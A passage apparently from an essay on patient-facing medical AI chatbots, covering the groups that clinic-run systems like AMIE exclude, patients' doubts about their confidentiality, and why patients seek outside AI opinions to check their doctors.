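These direct systems depend on the clinic knowing what the patient needs, and sometimes it doesn't. In the Boston study, two people had to drop out during the interview because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. One wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health, both of which the study excluded. Chen and colleagues note that outpatients in China rarely see the same specialist repeatedly. The patient may then be the only person who was at every appointment, and the only one who notices that two specialists disagree.

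Direct systems also leave out many people and subjects. AMIE's patients had to be registered at the clinic, speak mainly English and own a computer. The visit-preparation trial excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections. People may be among the most reluctant to raise these subjects with a doctor, and a chatbot that reports to the clinic won't feel private to them. AMIE's patients were more often neutral on only two points, its confidentiality and its honesty and trustworthiness.

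Some patients want an opinion that does not come from their doctor's employer. On the lymphoma forum, checking or challenging what doctors had said was the second most common use of AI. A patient who suspects a mistake has reason to ask elsewhere, even though a hospital's chatbot need not be biased toward its doctors. The one in Sichuan led to fewer prescriptions from the hospital's doctors. Closing the route to outside opinions would also do more harm in medicine than in software or mathematics, where an outsider can prove a point with a working reproducer or a machine-checked proof.

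Like a doctor who consults a model, she will get a more independent opinion if she describes the symptoms before she mentions anyone's diagnosis.
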